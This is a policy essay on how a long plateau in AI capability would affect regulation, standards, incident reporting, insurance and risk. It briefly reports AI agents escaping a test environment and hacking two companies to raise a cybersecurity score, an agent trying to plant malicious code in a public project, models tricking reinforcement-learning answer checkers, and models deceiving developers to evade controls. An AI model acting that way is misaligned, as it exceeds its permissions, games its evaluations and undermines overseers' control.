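Laws and insurers could give firms reasons to record and share their AI failures. Legislators, standards bodies and insurers have begun work on AI, and ten years without better models would give them time to catch up. But the new American state laws on frontier AI cover only companies that train the largest models, while most of the added harm during a plateau would come from wider use. Europe's rules on use start late and exempt many products as long as their design stays the same.

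### Easier to understand, harder to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He called this growing resistance to change "entrenchment".

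A plateau makes it easier to learn what a technology does, because people can watch its effects for years before another replaces it. But the technology also becomes harder to change, because more firms build their procedures around it every year.

Suppose an AI product spreads along the logistic curve from 10% to 90% of a million eventual users in ten years. A flaw harms one user in 10,000 each year, and removing it costs £10,000 per user. After two and a half years there would have been about 40 cases, and fixing the flaw for everyone then using the product would cost £2.5 billion. After seven and a half years there would have been about 290 cases, and the fix would cost £7.5 billion. The extra cases would narrow the margin of error on the harm rate from roughly 30% to 12%, but that is rarely worth tripling the cost of the fix. The first 40 cases are usually enough to act on, provided someone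 counts them. Slower harms, such as a loss of skill, might not show up in the first two and a half years.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and keeping alternatives available. A firm using AI could do this by signing a contract that lets it change supplier, or by giving its AI agents narrow permissions. Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how the people a technology affects would gain a say in such choices. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the conflict between knowledge and control is about more than timing, and mentions other scholars who put more weight on uncertainty. After ten years, people might still disagree about what AI had caused.

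### American laws aim at the frontier

California's SB 53 was the first American state law on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. MultiState (2025) notes that the law targets the companies that develop models, not the businesses that use them to deal with customers.

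New York and Illinois have since adopted the same thresholds. Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Whom it covers | Main dates | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | In force since January 2026 | 15 days |
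| New York RAISE Act | The same | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of AI for listed purposes | December 2027 and August 2028 | 15 days in most cases |

During a plateau, some of the American duties would apply less often. A developer has to publish a report on a model's risks only when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. Better tools around an unchanged model might not count as a substantial change, although they can make the model more dangerous.

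Large developers would still have to review their frameworks every year and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Illinois's auditors would also return every year to check whether each developer had followed its own framework. That is a narrower question than whether its models are safe, but the auditors should get better at checking compliance after years of auditing similar models.

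The training threshold would gradually become less effective. If algorithms for language models improved as quickly as those for image classifiers did between 2012 and 2019, then after a little over four years a developer could use fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to match a model that had taken 10²⁷. A newcomer could then train an equally capable model halfway through the decade without coming under any of the three laws.

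California's SB 53 includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, though legislators would still have to vote to change them.

Rules on how AI is used matter more in this scenario because its use keeps growing. A rule that requires hospitals to check AI-written notes covers more notes each year, whichever model wrote them. Much of this law already exists, though it doesn't mention AI. A hospital that harms a patient through carelessness can be liable whether the mistake began with a doctor or a chatbot. But general law rarely specifies in advance how much checking is enough.

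### Europe regulates use, with a gap for old products

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules in advance. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists AI for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as high-risk under the Act. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep documentation and show that they meet the requirements.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the rules start in August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected.

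A less noticed clause matters more if AI capability stands still. A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could reach thousands of new customers in the 2030s under this exemption.

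While AI is improving quickly, this gap should close by itself, because suppliers redesign their products to keep up with competitors. In a plateau they would have less reason to do so, and the exemption would discourage even redesigns that made a product safer. The regulation already sets a final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design has changed. Legislators could set a similar date for the rest of the market.

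The 2026 changes also softened a duty on firms that use AI, which now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that their staff know enough. This may be more realistic for a small business, but it makes a breach harder for a regulator to prove.

### More than three years for one standard

Laws such as the AI Act set general requirements and leave the technical detail to standards written by committees of experts. Companies don't have to use these standards. But once the European Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. This means regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

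In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce AI standards by April 2025. A presentation published by the Council of the European Union shows that deadline moving to August 2026. Because of the delay, the bodies can skip the formal vote on a draft that does well in public consultation and leave the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this shortcut as exceptional and temporary.

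The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it took legal effect on October 14, which was 41 months after the original request. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft for consultation in May, and the catalogue entry for *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, gives a publication date of January 2027.

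The new standard EN 18286 covers how a company organises, documents and controls its work on AI, so a company could follow it carefully and still sell a hiring tool that makes too many mistakes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates its effect. Standards with specific tests and error limits would help buyers more, but they are hard to write while each new model changes what is achievable.

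A plateau would clearly help standards committees. If each version of a standard takes 41 months, they could complete nearly three in a decade, and the second and third could draw on what went wrong under the first. The systems each version covered would also still be on sale when the committee finished writing it.

### Reports, and accidents that nearly happened

Frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York already require some incident reports. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois's go to its emergency management agency and attorney general. New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). All three require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

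SB 53 covers a narrow range of incidents. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escaped control. An AI tool that suggested slightly wrong doses to thousands of patients would not qualify, however many it harmed.

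The law also mostly excludes incidents that cause no harm. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that hurt someone. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that raises catastrophic risk. In AISI's exercise, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. California law would probably not have required anyone to report that attempt, although other projects could have learned from it.

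Aviation shows why near misses are worth collecting. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they were allowed to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

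In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, funds the system but does not see who sent a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings.

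Near-miss reports were only one reason flying became safer. After the crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and aircraft and training improved over the following decades. But the reports let investigators study a hazard before it kills anyone. If there are a hundred near misses for every accident, studying them gives investigators about a hundred times as many cases to learn from.

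An AI version could work especially well in a plateau. If one bank reported that an agent had nearly paid a false invoice, the report would be useful for years to every firm with the same model. The organisation collecting the reports should not also issue fines, and firms would need some protection for honest reports. They would probably also need a legal duty to report the worst cases, because a bank can avoid embarrassment by keeping quiet about a hazard and, unlike a pilot, is not risking death by doing so.

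### What do insurers need?

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often customers will claim and how much each claim will cost, then adding expenses and a margin for error. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms for AI mistakes and pays ten claims of £200,000 each in the first year, so it needs about £2,000 per firm to cover them. With so few claims, the right figure could plausibly be anywhere from £960 to £3,700. Ten similar years, with 100 claims in total, would narrow the range to about £1,600 to £2,400, but the insurer can't build up that record when the technology changes every six months.

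Without that history, some insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer WR Berkley had drafted a broader exclusion covering any use of AI. Others sell cover for AI risks. Since 2018, the German company Munich Re has insured buyers against AI that performs worse than promised. In 2025, a start-up called Armilla began selling similar cover through Lloyd's of London, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

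A plateau would help much less with common-mode failures. Suppose the 1,000 firms share one model, and there is a 1% chance each year that it fails and costs every firm £200,000. The average loss is still £2,000 per firm per year, but the insurer now needs £200 million available at all times. If keeping that money available costs 8% a year, it adds £16,000 to each premium, for a total of £18,000. The insurer would learn almost nothing about a risk of 1% a year from ten years without a failure. Governments have intervened to deal with comparable risks. The US Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents in 1957 and agreed to share insurers' terrorism losses in 2002, after many insurers had stopped covering terrorism.

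Premiums can change behaviour when a precaution lowers claims. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers refused to cover firms that let staff log in with only a password. Insurers of AI use could charge less to firms that keep logs, test their staff with planted errors, or require approval for large payments.

But they cannot make a firm pay for protecting other people unless the firm would be liable for harming them. In an earlier example, a manual fallback costs a firm £50,000 a year and saves it £18,000 in expected losses. An insurer covering those losses might save another £7,200 a year, because it would need to hold less money for a failure that hit all its customers. If the insurer passed on everything it saved, the discount would still cover only about half the cost of the fallback. This would be so even if the fallback also spared customers and suppliers much larger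 losses for which the firm was not liable.

Insurance therefore depends on who can sue. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations, and California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. People harmed by an AI system may still sue for negligence under ordinary law, but it can be difficult to prove that a developer or user was careless. EU countries are due to apply a revised product liability law that covers software from December 9, 2026. A person harmed by a defective AI system will then have to prove the defect and the damage, but not carelessness. Such claims would give European insurers a reason to charge for risky AI and, over a decade, a record to base their prices on.

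### Why the decade might be wasted

A plateau gives institutions time to catch up, but it may also make them less interested in doing so. New models keep AI in the news and on legislators' agendas. After three years without a striking advance, a committee would probably have moved on to something else. Spreadsheets were already widely used, yet broad legal pressure for controls on them came only after the Enron scandal.

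Meanwhile, opposition to AI laws could grow. Developers have already had some success in softening them. California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, and New York later made the same cut for first violations. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments in Illinois responded to concerns from Anthropic, a group called Secure AI, state officials and others, and delayed the law's effective date. Some of these changes may have improved the laws, for example by clarifying what an audit should include. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but if three quarters of firms came to depend on AI agents, a proposal to restrict those agents would face opposition in every legislator's district.

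Regulators also need people who understand the technology. The EU's July regulation calls on the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent expert staff, which suggests that legislators were worried about a shortage. Auditors are scarce too. According to the California Assembly, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required audits, but only from 2030, so that an auditing industry had time to grow. The final law left them out. A plateau might help with staffing, because experts would be easier to train if their knowledge stayed current for longer, and AI companies might compete less fiercely to hire them.

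Harms that never produce a distinct event are the hardest to address. The EU regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent, and the ban took effect within five months. Those images have identifiable victims and are obviously wrong. By contrast, nobody can identify the day doctors became worse at reading scans, or the young people who would have been hired ten years ago.

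Lead in petrol is a discouraging precedent. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and the final ban on its sale for road vehicles took effect in 1996. For much of that time, car makers designed engines around it. Genus and Stirling mention that in the 1930s one leading authority's findings became the basis for a wrong limit on safe exposure to lead. The technology was stable and widely used for decades, but controls came late because for many years few scientists independent of the industry were measuring the harm.

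Legislators can guard against this by deciding what to measure before they know the results. For example, a law could require yearly tests of doctors working without AI, and a public review if the results fell by a set amount, even if no single event had drawn attention to the decline.

### Resilience or restriction?

Much of the policy debate is about whether to keep dangerous AI away from people or to prepare society for its spread. Supporters of restriction argue that it is practical because few companies can train the most powerful models. According to research cited by Simons and colleagues, the necessary computing is easy to detect and measure, and governments can deny people access to it. One rule for a few developers can protect millions of people, including patients in a hospital that will never have the money to secure its old scanners. Some harms, such as an engineered epidemic,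 may also be so large that planning to recover afterwards is unacceptable.

Restrictions are most useful early in a plateau, while a frontier model is still expensive to copy. Suppose training one costs $1 billion today. If hardware gets 30% cheaper each year and algorithms improve as quickly as they did for image classifiers, matching the model would cost about $70 million after three years and about $130,000 after ten. Actual costs would be higher, since a developer also has to pay for data and staff. But once small businesses can afford to build such a model, a rule that applies only to a few large companies cannot control it.

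The argument for resilience is that it helps no matter who has the model. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring how well a country could withstand AI risks, using indicators such as how quickly organisations install security fixes and how much medicine is in reserve. When they tried the method on Australia, they found signs of gaps in medical stockpiles, in screening purchases of dangerous materials and in the government's own cybersecurity. But without a baseline, they could not say whether the country was prepared enough. Repeating the measurement every year while AI capability stood still would at least show whether the country was becoming better prepared.

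Resilience also has a political weakness. Simons and colleagues note that technology companies have used the word to argue against regulation, and that it can shift responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people who live with it. The benefits of resilience are spread so widely that nobody has much reason to pay for them. A government that chose resilience over regulation but never funded it would have neither form of protection.

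Restriction and resilience need not compete, because restriction can lengthen the adaptation buffer in which governments build resilience. Some limits, such as DNA screening and a ban on agents making large payments on their own, would still work after the models had spread. Legislators could set conditions for lifting limits on the models themselves, such as working disease monitoring and replacements for the oldest hospital equipment. Developers that wanted to sell more freely would then have a reason to help pay for the monitoring and the new equipment.

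## How might a plateau begin, how likely is it, and what happens when it ends?

A plateau's effect on safety would depend partly on why progress stopped. A technical limit would stop every developer. A shortage of money would shrink safety budgets too, and an agreement to slow down would stop only those who kept to it. As of December 2026, AI is still improving quickly and a ten-year standstill looks unlikely, though a shorter one is easier to imagine. The riskiest time could come just after a plateau ends, when a much better model might quickly reach millions of people who already depended on the old one.

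### If the methods run out

Developers could run out of ways to improve their models. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, describes a "data wall", where companies have already trained on all the good data on the internet and artificial data is a poor substitute. Reinforcement learning still brings gains in this scenario, but each subject needs its own program to check the model's answers, and models often learn to trick that program instead of mastering the task.

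CFG's scenario has progress flattening by late 2026, which did not happen. If progress did flatten later, it would do so for every developer, so rivals would catch up with the leader and nobody could gain a lasting lead by rushing out the next model. The plateau would end with a discovery, which is hard to foresee. In Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science suggests that transformative AI would then require fundamentally new model designs, and expects companies to keep looking for them.

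### If money, chips or power run short

Technology companies increasingly borrow to pay for AI. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

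The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. The Bank warns that such links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. It also reports repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. None of this is a prediction of a crash, and the Bank considers the British financial system resilient.

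A loss of investor confidence could stop frontier progress because each step forward has needed more expensive computing than the last. Leicht (2024) argued in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that investors might pull back if profits did not arrive soon. Slow Burn includes such a market correction in 2028. Many start-ups collapse, while the biggest companies survive and focus more on selling the models they already have. Cuts in investment hold back safety research.

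After a financial crash, someone could buy a bankrupt company's data centre and rent out its chips cheaply. That would help AI spread while research shrank, although firms short of money might put off adopting it. If a war or a lack of electricity caused a shortage of computing power instead, AI would become more expensive to use as well as to build, so its spread would slow along with progress.

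Heavy use can also slow research without any crisis, since both need the same chips. Leicht points out in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that each year's supply of computing power depends mostly on decisions made years earlier, so when customers use more, less remains for training. Fast progress also strains companies' organisation and provokes public opposition. Leicht expects these frictions to slow progress whenever it speeds up. They should ease as progress slows, so they are a better explanation for slower progress than for a plateau.

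A shortage might not stop everyone either. The Government Office for Science thinks slower progress could make it more likely that China overtakes the United States, and in its scenario China has unrivalled energy and manufacturing capacity. A financial crisis centred on American companies could therefore halt their progress while AI kept advancing elsewhere.

### If developers agree to slow down

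On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its training.

A week later, more than 1,100 employees of leading technology firms signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Standard, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).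 Their aim is to have the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead sponsors of three US state laws on frontier AI called on developers to agree immediately on a common pace.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing AI development, a much milder step than a plateau. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make models safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

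A ten-year plateau would last about 40 times as long as the longest wait that Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Even during that wait, people and older models could continue the research. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, and it has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

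With competitors that close behind, no company could cause a plateau by stopping alone, because frontier capability would start rising again as soon as a rival overtook the leader. If every company with a leading closed model stopped, open-weight developers could overtake them within months, since they were four months behind in May 2026. Ten years of restraint would require every capable developer, including those in China, to accept the same limit and let others check that they kept to it.

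If such an agreement held, safety research could do better than after a crash, because companies would still have money, staff and chips. Amodei says Anthropic's six-week delay helped it move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

| Cause | Who stops | Effect on safety research | What would end the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | Everyone, sooner or later | More time, if someone keeps paying | A new method |
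| Shortage of money | Companies that depend on investors | Smaller budgets | Investors' return |
| Shortage of chips or power | Whoever cannot get them | Fewer experiments | New factories and power stations, or peace |
| Agreement | Only those who keep to it | More staff and computing available | A decision to resume, or a breach |

### How likely is a plateau?

The latest measurements show little sign of a plateau. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new time-horizon data show some capabilities still growing exponentially.

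AI is also speeding up its own development. METR studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

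The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress later.

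Other tests show that people still do some tasks better than AI. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another METR test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, progress could stall in work that depends on judgement while AI kept improving at coding and mathematics.

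With faster progress, AI would also reach any technical limit sooner, and would then freeze at a higher level. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, a plateau that began a year from now would start with horizons eight times as long as today's. Defenders would have the same ten years to prepare for more capable attackers.

Many well-known forecasts estimate when AI will reach a certain level, but not how likely a plateau is. A late date could mean slow, steady progress or a long plateau followed by a jump. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, in the 2030s. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

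A rough estimate needs two numbers, the chance a that progress stalls in the next few years and the chance q, each year after that, that it resumes. The probability of a stall that lasts at least n years is then

a(1 − q)ⁿ

| Chance of a stall by 2030 | Yearly chance of resumption | Stall of three years or more | Stall of ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 15% | 18% | 6% |
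| 50% | 5% | 43% | 30% |

These inputs are guesses. The evidence from late 2026 fits the first two rows better than the third, because progress is accelerating and many well-funded companies would keep looking for a way past any obstacle. Leicht also expects plateaus to be temporary, since cheaper computing and better algorithms would eventually bring investors back. A decade without progress therefore seems unlikely, with perhaps a few per cent probability, but a pause of several years is likely enough for governments to plan for.

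### What builds up in the meantime

An overhang is a stock of unused potential, such as chips, methods or untried uses, that could later produce a sudden jump. Leicht argues in a 2024 article that computing would keep getting cheaper during a plateau, because other industries also pay for better chips. If hardware costs fell 30% a year, the same money would buy six times as much computing after five years and 35 times after ten. Researchers would also publish ideas that nobody had tried at full scale.

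Test scores rise roughly with the logarithm of computing, so a 35-fold increase in computing would raise them only about one and a half times as much as a tenfold increase. If a technical limit caused the plateau, the extra computing might achieve very little until someone found a better method. That method could then use ten years' worth of cheaper chips at once, so progress could be abrupt.

The main reply is that the chips may not exist, because if demand for AI fell, companies would cancel data centres and stop replacing old equipment. That is a good reply if a crash causes the plateau, but it fits poorly with a decade of spreading use, which would require chips to serve the added users.

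Those chips would be busy, though. Suppose a developer used 100,000 chips to train its last model before the plateau, and ten years later has a million chips serving customers. If it moved a fifth of them to training, it would have twice as many as before, and they could be better chips. But it would have to turn away customers or keep them waiting, and hospitals and banks might have contracts that forbid this. The larger danger may come from an agreement that limits training but lets companies keep buying chips, because they could resume training as soon as the agreement broke down.

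Leicht also describes an overhang of adoption, which would remain even if no spare chips had piled up. Few people depended on ChatGPT when it appeared, so its early faults did limited damage. After ten years of diffusion, a supplier could replace the model in an existing product, and the new model would immediately have the old one's access to records and payments. A fault that harms one user in 10,000 each year would cause ten cases in the first year if the product had 100,000 users, but 90 if 900,000 people switched to it at once.

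The effect on jobs could be similarly sudden. Leicht compares the automation of weaving, which came quickly and led to violent uprisings, with that of farming, which was slow enough for people to move to cities and find other work. With a plateau, workers and governments might face slow automation for ten years and then fast automation when the plateau ends.

### Would institutions be ready?

A society that had used the plateau well could cope with a sudden jump in AI capability better than today's society could. It would have fixed many old software flaws, and its hospitals and banks would have tested what happens when their AI fails. Some defences would also work against more capable AI, such as stockpiles of protective equipment or a rule that two people must approve large payments. Others would become less effective. A scanner that found every flaw the old model could find might miss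 flaws that a better model would quickly find, and auditing methods might not work on a new design.

Leicht worries that politicians would waste a plateau. They might lose interest in regulation, and companies might press them to remove safeguards in the hope of restarting progress. People who had warned of fast-growing risks would look wrong, so politicians might ignore their next warning. The Government Office for Science also suggests that slower progress could leave institutions "surprised" by a later breakthrough, but adds that organisations might instead have more time to prepare.

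These claims rest on argument rather than observation, but the long wait for spreadsheet controls gives them some support. Enron's role in ending that wait also suggests that a scandal can revive interest in an old technology. Ten years of wider AI use would probably bring several scandals, though the resulting laws would address the failures of existing models.

Relaxing would also be partly reasonable. Suppose the plateau is equally likely to come from a hard limit, in which case it has a 2% chance of ending each year, or from a temporary obstacle, in which case it has a 20% chance. At first, the chance that it ends within a year is 11%. After ten years without progress, a hard limit looks much more likely, and the chance has fallen to about 4%. But by then computing is 35 times cheaper and far more work depends on AI, so a jump would be less likely in any given year but could do much more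 damage.

Leicht therefore recommends building up regulators' expertise and access to information, instead of writing narrow rules for one predicted future. He also advises people who want stricter rules to acknowledge that progress may stall, so that a stall does not discredit them.

### Signs that progress is resuming

CFG's scenario includes a missed warning. In 2027, a leading company succeeds in a last attempt with five times more computing than any public model has used. Policymakers treat the result as an isolated success. Rivals hire away the company's researchers and learn its methods. Four months later, an open-weight developer has a comparable model. The scenario is invented, but its four-month gap matches the recent lag of open-weight models behind leading ones, so an annual review could easily come too late.

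Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that automates most of the work in more than half of AI research. Governments would have to set such thresholds above the level at which AI capability stopped improving. The current horizon of about 60 hours is a week and a half of full-time work, so a plateau that began now would start not far below the first threshold.

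| Sign | Who could see it first | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise with tools and computing held fixed | Independent testers | The model may have seen the questions in training |
| AI completes much longer projects alone | Testers and developers | Better tools may explain the gain |
| AI does a growing share of AI research | Developers and evaluators inside them | Staff may overestimate how much it helps |
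| Companies move many chips from customers to training | Cloud companies | An expensive attempt may fail |
| One company pulls ahead after years of near-equality | Customers and testers | Its product may be better around the same model |
| Rivals suddenly compete for one team of researchers | Other researchers | The team may have found a cheaper method, not a better one |

Two or three signs together should be enough for a government to act, though no single sign would be. It could then ask developers to release new models to a small group of customers first, and ask hospitals and banks to keep the old model running until the new one had passed their tests.

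The earliest signs of a plateau would probably appear inside companies. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun doing so. During a plateau, these evaluators might find nothing new for years, and a company trying to save money could decide it no longer needed them.
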